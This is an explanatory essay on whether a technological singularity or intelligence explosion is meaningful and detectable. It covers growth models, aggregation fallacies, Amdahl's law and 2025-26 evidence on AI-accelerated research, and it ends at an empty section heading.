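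A reader of the 2026 repost objected that a society could go through a phase transition, as boiling water does, while the quantity driving it rises smoothly. A chart of growth rates can't show whether a society is close to such a transition. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused this kind of transition with an intelligence explosion, and said that one could come "any day now". His original argument is still a valid objection to locating the singularity where an exponential curve looks steep, but it no longer supports his conclusion that the concept is meaningless.

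### Insiders and outsiders

Observers can also differ in speed. Hutter imagines a society of software minds, whom he calls insiders, and compares their experience with that of biological people outside. If more computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings by the same factor, their thoughts keep pace with their clocks and they notice no change. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, the insiders have an endless future that fits into a finite time outside, and the outside world eventually appears to them to halt.

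Insiders remain unaware of their own acceleration only if everything they deal with speeds up with them. In Hutter's scenario, however, they send designs for better computers to factories in the physical world. If they run a million times faster than people do, a one-day wait for a delivery lasts about 2,700 years for them. Insiders who wait longer and longer for new hardware can work out that they have accelerated.

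The outsiders have the opposite problem. At first they can record the insiders and watch in slow motion, but at a thousandfold speed an hour of recording takes six weeks to watch, so they fall further behind. Eventually their equipment cannot keep up, and they can monitor only coarse statistical properties of the machines. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its data, and maximally compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it. Outsiders might therefore see fewer signs of intelligence as the society becomes more intelligent.

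Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. The two groups could in principle agree about speed by counting computations per second of outside time, but they might never agree about intelligence, because outsiders can't tell what the computations achieve. This makes a singularity hard to detect from some positions but doesn't make the idea contradictory.

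Mathematicians were recently in a mild version of the outsiders' position. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the community that maintains Lean's mathematical library said it was fully confident that the proof was correct. But in ordinary language the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. The proof is still far from noise, because people can check it and know exactly what it proves.

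### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Some AI executives say that the singularity has already begun, which would make everyone alive a participant. Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026), an Israeli news report, reports that in January 2025 Altman posted that the singularity was near but that it was unclear which side of it we were on. By June he was sure, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Early in 2026 Musk called it the year of the singularity. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the AI company Midjourney, who said that AI coding tools had helped him finish more projects in one holiday than in a decade.

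In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Google's developer conference that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In July Altman said in a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* (2026) reports that after the Riemann proof, Musk posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that the post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

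Altman's essay includes a version of Kelly's argument. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and offers this as a reason the singularity will feel manageable to people living through it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the same observation in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, but concludes that a steep view ahead is no evidence of a critical point, because the view is the same from anywhere on an exponential. Seth is right, so Altman needs evidence other than the shape of the curve. Seth also thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, but hindsight wouldn't help on a pure exponential, because the past always looks flat.

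In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis says he takes "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". Taken literally, that definition would also have fit Franklin's era. But Hassabis mentions some signs that set the present apart, such as AI agents starting to be useful and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he does not expect the world to wake up one day with a superintelligence. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman also sees no single tipping point. A singularity can last for years without a sharp beginning, as the Industrial Revolution did, but people still need some way to tell those years from earlier ones.

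### What could a participant observe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when we enter the singularity. In remarks quoted by The Week, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon and "everything still seems the same as before". This is a fair description of a very large black hole. But physicists can calculate where the horizon is from the hole's mass, so a traveller who felt nothing could still know that she had crossed it. Nobody has a comparable theory for technology. Bostrom's analogy shows how Altman could be right even though daily life seems unchanged, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

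If the horizon is a point of no return, it matters whether people could still stop. Gary Marcus says they can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and fail to do so mainly out of greed. Hutter finds the question harder, because a spaceship near a black hole might be able to escape in principle and still be doomed because its engines are too weak. He thinks the answer for society depends on how much free will one attributes to it. A successful worldwide halt would show that society had not yet passed the point, but the absence of a halt is weaker evidence that it has, because people may be able to stop and not want to.

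If the horizon is a limit on prediction, a participant can check how well forecasts turn out. Altman's own record counts slightly against his claim that humanity is past the event horizon. In the essay that made this claim, he predicted that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. The Riemann proof appeared that November, and it seems clearly to count as a novel insight. His successful forecast supports his view that AI is advancing quickly, but it also suggests that people could still predict at least seventeen months ahead.

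Participants can also look for thresholds. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein test", in which a model that knows nothing discovered after 1901 has to produce the theories Einstein published in 1905. Because the target is historical, nobody can move it as machines improve. But Hassabis means it as a test for human-level general intelligence, and a machine could pass it without any change in the pace of progress.

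AI has moved quickly toward other thresholds. In July, Live Science cited a score of 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills on which people score close to 100. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7 per cent on comparable terms. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk's November post by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most teenagers learn to drive in about twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence, so Musk can cite the proof to support his view while LeCun cites the limits of self-driving cars to support a different one.

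Evidence about the pace of progress does not require such an agreement. Altman writes that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, which would be a 10-fold or 120-fold speed-up. Kelly's mirage could not produce that speed-up, because an exponential grows by the same percentage in every two-year period, however steep it looks. To conclude that the growth rate was rising, a participant would need to see doubling times shorten several times in a row, since a single short one could reflect a temporary jump.

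Such evidence may arrive late. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, the first three doublings took 10, 5 and 2.5 years. A participant would have seen all three only after 17.5 years, and the quantity would become infinite at 20 years.

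## When does a claim about the parts hold for the whole?

People often use evidence about one level of organisation to draw conclusions about another. They time a single AI model to forecast the economy, or chart ten thousand years of world output to forecast a laboratory's progress. Some inferences of this kind are safe. For example, we can work out a computer's weight by adding up the weights of its components, but rates of progress rarely add up so simply.

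### Composition and its reverse

The fallacy of composition is the assumption that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole. Any one AI laboratory could speed up its work by hiring researchers away from its rivals, but they couldn't all do so at once, because the field would have no more researchers than before.

The reverse mistake is to assume that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. One version is the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, though weak, at 0.118 on a scale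 from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relationship. But when Robinson compared the percentages for whole states, the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with higher percentages of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

Both results are correct. Immigrants had settled mostly in the North and West, where native-born people were less likely to be illiterate than in the South. Two imaginary states of 1,000 people each show how this works. In both, 10 per cent of the foreign-born are illiterate. The first has 200 foreign-born residents, and 1 per cent of its natives are illiterate, so its overall rate is 2.8 per cent. The second has only 20 foreign-born residents, but 8 per cent of its natives are illiterate, so its overall rate is about 8 per cent. Immigrants are less literate than natives in both states, yet the state with more immigrants is more literate.

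State percentages can't show this, because they don't identify which people are illiterate. If we know only that the first state has 200 foreign-born residents and 28 illiterate residents, the number who are both could be anything from 0 to 28. Robinson concluded that researchers could almost never substitute a correlation between groups for one between individuals. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, agrees that this substitution works only in very rare situations.

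Correlations can also change with the size of the groups. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the census's nine large regions, although all three figures cover the same people.

Such reversals also occur outside old census data. *Mind the level* criticises two psychological studies that tested theories about individuals on data about nations. One found a correlation of −0.50 between a country's religiosity and its people's satisfaction with life, but more religious individuals tend to be more satisfied. AI use could produce a similar reversal. Suppose that laboratories whose staff use AI heavily also have the most chips. They might progress fastest even if, within each laboratory, the heaviest users of AI got the least done.

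Facts about groups still matter. Harvard Medical School reports that a team reanalysed Robinson's data, accepted his calculations and argued that later scientists had read too much into them. Laws that segregate a state's schools, for example, affect what its residents can learn, but a researcher who studied the residents of only one state could not measure that effect.

### When does an economy behave like one firm?

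Economists have worked out the exact conditions under which a claim about the parts holds for the whole in one important case, the production function. This is a rule that gives a firm's output from its inputs, such as machines and workers. Growth economists usually assume that a whole economy has one too, so that its total capital and total labour determine its total output.

Suppose two workshops have ten machines and ten workers between them, and each workshop's output is the square root of the product of its machines and workers. If each has five of both, each produces 5 and the total output is 10. If one has nine machines and one worker, and the other has one machine and nine workers, each produces 3 and the total output is 6. Total output therefore depends on how the machines and workers are divided between the workshops, as well as on the total inputs.

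In 1948 André Nataf proved that when firms can divide the inputs in any way at all, total inputs determine total output only if machines and labour contribute separately to each firm's output. An extra worker would have to add the same amount to the output of a firm with one machine as to that of a firm with a thousand. In 1953 W. M. Gorman considered firms that face the same prices and choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Totals are then enough for the two workshops, because both would have one machine per worker and together produce 10, however unequal their sizes. But in general, totals are enough under Gorman's conditions only if all firms need additional inputs in the same proportions when they expand.

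The economist Franklin Fisher studied the more realistic case in which workers can change firms but machines stay where they are. Even if doubling all of a firm's inputs always doubles its output, a single total for capital exists only if a machine in one firm is equivalent to some fixed number of machines in any other. If there are several kinds of worker and product, all firms facing the same wages and prices would also have to hire the same mix of workers and make the same mix of products, which a bakery and a chip factory do not. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, describe the problems as insurmountable.

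Economists still use these functions. According to *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018), critics at Cambridge in England won the theoretical argument in the 1950s and 1960s but had no convenient alternative. The critics also showed, in a result that bears directly on the singularity, that every kind of capital good can have diminishing returns, so that each additional unit adds less than the last, while the economy's capital as a whole does not. Baqaee and Farhi therefore derive the function for the whole economy from the network of firms and their suppliers instead of assuming its shape. Even then, they must assume that the economy has no distortions, such as monopoly pricing, and that consumers divide their spending the same way whether they are rich or poor.

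The same problem arises for anyone who adds up the researchers and chips at all AI laboratories and expects the totals to determine the field's progress. If one laboratory had most of the chips and another had most of the researchers, the field might progress much more slowly than one would expect from the totals.

### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole is exponential, even though each single technology follows an S-curve. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears the limits of its method. In his account, overall progress stays exponential because a new technology takes over when the old one stalls. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors and integrated circuits followed.

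This is consistent, but it doesn't follow from the S-curves. Suppose each technology improves some capability 100-fold and then stalls, and its successor continues from there. The table shows when each technology stalls if each lasts ten years, if each lasts half as long as the one before, and if each lasts twice as long as the one before.

| Technology | Total improvement | Equal intervals | Halving intervals | Doubling intervals |
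|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100-fold | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| Second | 10,000-fold | year 20 | year 15 | year 30 |
| Third | 1 million-fold | year 30 | year 17.5 | year 70 |
| Fourth | 100 million-fold | year 40 | year 18.75 | year 150 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | year 20 | never |

If the intervals are equal, capability grows by an average of 58 per cent a year and overall growth is exponential, as Kurzweil says. If each interval is half the one before, the sequence would pass through infinitely many technologies and end at year 20. If each interval is twice the one before, average growth falls from 58 per cent a year to 26 per cent and then to 12 per cent.

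The first technology has the same history in all three cases, which differ only in when its successors arrive. An engineer who knew everything about it up to year 10 therefore could not tell which case she was in. The size of each improvement also matters. If successors arrive every ten years but each improvement is only the square root of the last (100-fold, 10-fold, about 3-fold and so on), the total never exceeds 10,000-fold, so the whole levels off even though new technologies keep arriving.

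Kurzweil therefore needs separate evidence about successors. The history of computing provides some, since each replacement arrived in time to continue the trend. He also argues that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and points out that computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year. Growing spending explains why successors might arrive on time, but it can't keep growing at the same rate forever. World output in 2005 was a little under $50 trillion, so spending on computing could outgrow the economy by a factor of about fifty at most. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy.

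### Is the whole an S-curve too?

Kurzweil supports his case for steady acceleration with a list of 28 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the size of a change multiplied by the wait until the next one, so a milestone followed by a short wait counts as a large change. These sizes fit an exponential, but they also fit a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-curve with a ceiling. Modis preferred the logistic, which implied that change was then about as fast as it would ever be and that the waits between milestones would soon lengthen.

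Modis's main reason was that growth in nature levels off, as when a species multiplies until it fills its niche. But inferring from this that all technology must level off soon is another fallacy of composition. Each species may follow an S-curve even if the history of life as a whole does not, because new species have repeatedly opened up new niches, as plants did for animals by spreading onto land. Modis needs independent evidence that there is a ceiling on technology and of how high that ceiling is.

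Kurzweil accepts that the supply of matter and energy for computers sets a ceiling, so he and Modis disagree about how high it is. Early data can't settle this, just as they couldn't for hyperbolic growth. If a quantity on a logistic curve starts out growing at 58 per cent a year, it is only 10 per cent below the matching exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Less than five years later, it reaches half its ceiling.

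A chain of technologies makes this harder still, because each time one stalls, the whole seems to have reached its ceiling. Modis later acknowledged, in *Strengths and Weaknesses of S-Curves* (2007), that fitted curves tend to underestimate the ceiling. The two forecasts do differ about the future, since an exponential requires the waits between milestones to keep shrinking. But checking this requires deciding which recent events count as milestones, and that is the weak point of all such lists.

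### Cities that have to keep innovating

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues proposed a model in which innovations keep interrupting a run towards infinity. They compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and similar outputs rise faster than population N, roughly as N^1.15. A city twice as large therefore produces about 11 per cent more per person. They then supposed that a city spends part of its income on the upkeep of its residents and uses the rest to grow:

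dN/dt = (Y·N^β − R·N) / E

Here Y sets the level of income, R is the upkeep per person, E is the cost of adding a person, and β is the exponent, about 1.15. If β were below 1, upkeep would catch up with income and the city would level off. If β were exactly 1, a city whose income exceeded its upkeep would grow exponentially. With β above 1, a large enough city reaches infinite population in a finite time. When upkeep is small compared with income, the equation becomes the one behind the doomsday forecast, with e = 0.15.

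In the model, a city escapes by making a major innovation, which changes its income and costs and starts a new cycle of growth. But the new cycle starts from a larger population, which shortens the time to the next infinite date. If nothing else differs, a city with ten times as many people has about 71 per cent as long. Innovations must therefore come more and more often, unless each one slows growth enough to compensate. As with the chain of technologies, whether this could continue forever depends on how fast the intervals shrink.

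The model's weak point is its exponent. Bettencourt, West and their colleagues estimated it by comparing many cities, but the model applies it to the growth of one city over time. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tested that kind of step in *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities* (2018), using traffic delays in 101 American cities over three decades. As the cities grew, their delays did not follow the curve that fitted the comparison across cities. The exponent can also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many boundaries for cities in England and Wales and found that many exponents changed, while the exponent for income stayed close to 1. This is a serious problem for the model, because at exactly 1 it no longer predicts infinite growth at a finite date. A singularity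 that depends on where the boundary is drawn fails the test that a concept should survive small changes of grain.

### From the world economy to a laboratory

Applying a claim about one level to another first requires a mechanism that connects the two. Individuals' literacy cannot be inferred from state figures, because those figures do not link illiteracy to particular people. The argument must also specify which inputs stay fixed. One laboratory can speed up its progress by hiring more researchers, but a field with a fixed supply of researchers cannot. Finally, there must be evidence at both levels that the relationship holds across all the sizes, speeds and periods the argument covers. A curve fitted across cities in one year may not describe how a single city changes over thirty years.

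These requirements create difficulties for an argument that applies a pattern from world history to AI laboratories. The argument is that Kremer's feedback between population and ideas should also operate inside a laboratory, only much faster, because AI systems can do research and can be copied.

The mechanism in a laboratory would be similar, but copies of one AI model might differ from Kremer's inventors. A thousand copies might all have the same idea, or they might share what they learn far better than a thousand people could, and we can't tell which from the history of population.

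The inputs also differ. As the world's population grew over the centuries, people cleared more land and made more tools, but a laboratory that multiplied its AI researchers within a few months would have to work mostly with the chips and electricity it already had. The historical record contains no period in which the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while their equipment stayed the same.

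The range is the hardest requirement to meet. World output has never grown by much more than 7 per cent a year, and the estimates for early history are centuries apart. The claims about laboratories, however, are about doublings within a year or less. Even a perfect record of the world total would fit many different histories of its parts. For example, nobody could have used Britain's slow average growth during the Industrial Revolution to work out how fast its cotton industry was growing.

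World history gives some support to the idea of an explosion in AI research, because it suggests that feedback between ideas and the number of people having them can speed up growth for a very long time. But it doesn't show how strong that feedback would be in a laboratory. To estimate that, we would need to know how much faster a laboratory's models improve when it doubles its research effort and keeps its chips the same.

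## Would AI that improves AI set off an explosion in AI research?

AI that is good at research tasks would set off an explosion in AI research only if its help with individual tasks sped up a whole laboratory, and the laboratory's faster progress kept accelerating further progress. I. J. Good skipped both steps in his original argument, and most of the present dispute is about them.

### Where Good's argument changes level

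Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than any person at designing machines, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

But large teams designed today's AI models, building on one another's work and using enormous numbers of chips. A machine could be better than each of a thousand researchers and still make slower progress than the thousand working together. Chalmers makes the same jump when he writes that a machine more intelligent than humans "will be better than humans at designing machines", since "humans" can mean each human or all humans together.

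Copying the machine can repair this step, because a laboratory that runs a thousand copies has a team to match the human one. But the number of copies depends on how many chips the laboratory has, so the repaired argument is about a laboratory and its equipment rather than a single machine.

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
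2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving, such as programming or machine learning, and that improving the method will yield AI+. These arguments all concern what kind of machine people can build, so they stay at one level of analysis. The third premise changes level because it describes what happens once machines do the research. Chalmers bases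 it on Good's reasoning and on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Neither includes chips, experiments or the time experiments take.

Chalmers also qualifies each premise. The second and third steps happen "soon after" the one before, by which he means within decades, whereas people now argue about months or years. They also happen only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A shortage of chips fits the definition, although it is unlike his examples. If it counts as a defeater, Chalmers's argument could be sound even if no laboratory ever sees an explosion.

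### From tasks to a laboratory

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation brings limited gains, because the rest takes as long as before. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the part AI can't help with and 8 days for everything else, so the laboratory is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the laboratory can never become more than five times as fast.

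Amdahl's law explains why large speedups on one task may do little to speed up research as a whole. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If work of this kind took up a tenth of a laboratory's time, the first result would make the laboratory 1.07 times as fast and the second 1.11 times.

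The tasks that AI does worst therefore matter most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

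Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. Even if the work Claude led had taken no time, Anthropic's research and development would be only 1.35 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law, unless AI also helped with the rest.

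But Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, and researchers with AI tools do more of the tasks that have become quicker. METR therefore distinguishes how much AI speeds up people's old tasks, how much it speeds up their new ones, and how much it adds to the value of their work. A researcher who now makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the nine extra charts may add little value.

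In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per person as they did before coding agents, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase would mean for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that lets people adjust their mix of work, she becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix, so she could at most double her output of everything, code included. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the engineers now do far more coding relative to their other work or that the code has become more long-winded, which METR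 mentions as a possibility.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, and found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the results unreliable. More and more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those whom AI helped most. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken them.

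METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that gives a model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. The random assignment makes this good evidence about the difference between the two models on that task. But it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it, and a laboratory does many things besides speeding up scripts.

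Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on people's judgement of their own productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In March, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, though The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) also doubted a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, criticising its sample size and the framing of its questions. It objected, too, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI can do all of it. This objection is sound, since in the 80 per cent example a laboratory more than triples its speed even though people still do a fifth of the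 old workload unaided.

It is also uncertain how much employees' productivity gains speed up the company as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall rate of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, the required gain would be roughly fortyfold. Assuming that each doubling of employees' productivity increases the company's rate of progress by the same proportion, a fourfold gain would make Anthropic's progress about 1.3 times as fast, and the twelvefold gain that some employees reported in October would make it about 1.6 times as fast.

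### When does each improvement come sooner than the last?

An explosion in AI research requires progress to shorten the time that further progress takes, so a laboratory that becomes three times as fast and stays at that speed has not had one. A simple model from the economics of research gives the condition for an explosion.

Let A be the amount of AI work that a laboratory can get out of a fixed set of chips. Better software raises A. If AI does all the research, then doubling A doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The return to effort, λ, determines how much this helps: doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find as software improves, at a rate β, so that each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together these make the growth rate of software proportional to

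A^(λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with e = λ − β. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes one year.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | equally long | 23% longer |
| Time to a 1,000-fold improvement | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Time to a million-fold improvement | 7.2 years | 20 years | 273 years |
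| Time to an infinite improvement | 7.7 years | never | never |

Real software can't improve without limit, so the bottom row only marks where the formula has to fail. The important rows are the ones above it, where a fairly small change in λ, which would be hard to detect in real data, turns a seven-year wait into one of nearly three centuries.

A value of λ above 1 would be surprising, because large groups of researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. But progress speeds up if and only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it still speeds up, though more gently. Each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about fifteen times as long as the first.

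### The dispute over returns to research

In most fields, maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on that research.

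Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but he considers the claim that it will grow so fast extraordinary and badly supported. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. To match this in the model above, λ would have to exceed β by about 0.8, four times the margin in the first column of the table. Thorstad argues that those who predict such growth need to provide strong evidence for it, though he does not claim it is impossible.

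Falling research productivity alone does not rule out an explosion, however, as Thorstad's chip example shows. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so λ was about five times β. If chips could have done the research themselves, with effort rising in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated rapidly even though ideas were becoming much harder to find.

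The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that doubling A doubles useful research effort. Doubling the number of transistors every two years for fifty years multiplies it by about 33 million, and Thorstad asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times as intelligent. Having twice as many transistors is not equivalent to having twice as many researchers. The same question applies to software. If doubling A less than doubles useful research effort, λ has to be larger to compensate.

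Forethought, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the returns directly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the ratio r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. It draws on estimates by researchers at Epoch AI, who compared past improvements in software with the research that went into them. They found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden put r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their simulations gave a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These results depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's judgement, as the ninefold range for r suggests.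 The underlying data also come from research by humans, whose numbers grew slowly while their computers improved.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it shows only that β is greater than zero, not that β is greater than λ.

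In September, Ramez Naam gave four reasons to doubt such an explosion: AI could automate only short pieces of research, returns were diminishing, further progress would take exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in three years. In both fields a computer can check many of the results, so models can train on thousands of attempts. Patel also expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person, by thinking ten times as fast and working around the clock.

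OpenAI's figures fit Naam's first point better than Patel's analogy. Agents do best at monitoring a training run and still fail at most tasks that take four to eight hours. But their success rate on those longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the figures are a weak basis for predicting what agents will be unable to do two years from now.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Patel's researchers would be fifty times as productive only if they never had to wait for chips. AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing how well they work. If an experiment takes a week on a given set of chips, thinking of it sooner doesn't make it run faster.

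How badly this limits a laboratory depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a lack of chips by working harder or thinking more carefully. If σ is below 1, progress has a ceiling however many researchers the laboratory adds. In a common version of the formula, with chips and researchers equally important at the start, unlimited research labour can speed up progress by at most

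2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times. That is twofold for σ = 0.5, 16-fold for 0.8 and 512-fold for 0.9. At 1 or above there is no ceiling.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis σ was about 2.6, which means researchers could easily replace chips. σ fell close to zero, meaning researchers could hardly replace chips, when they assumed that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest current models, so that each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The same data therefore support either an unlimited speed-up or almost none, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

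Even when σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, a fixed supply of chips can reverse the result of the returns model. Suppose that λ is 1.2 and β is 1, as in the first column of the table, but that labour and chips each account for half of research effort. Adding AI researchers then has the same effect as if λ were 0.6, and each doubling of A takes 32 per cent longer than the last instead of 13 per cent less time. Better software can undo this if it also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, each doubling again takes 13 per cent less time than the last.

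OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value 1 per cent of their computing power somewhat more than 1 per cent of their staff. They do not seem to regard computing power as a minor input to research.

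### METR's findings at Anthropic

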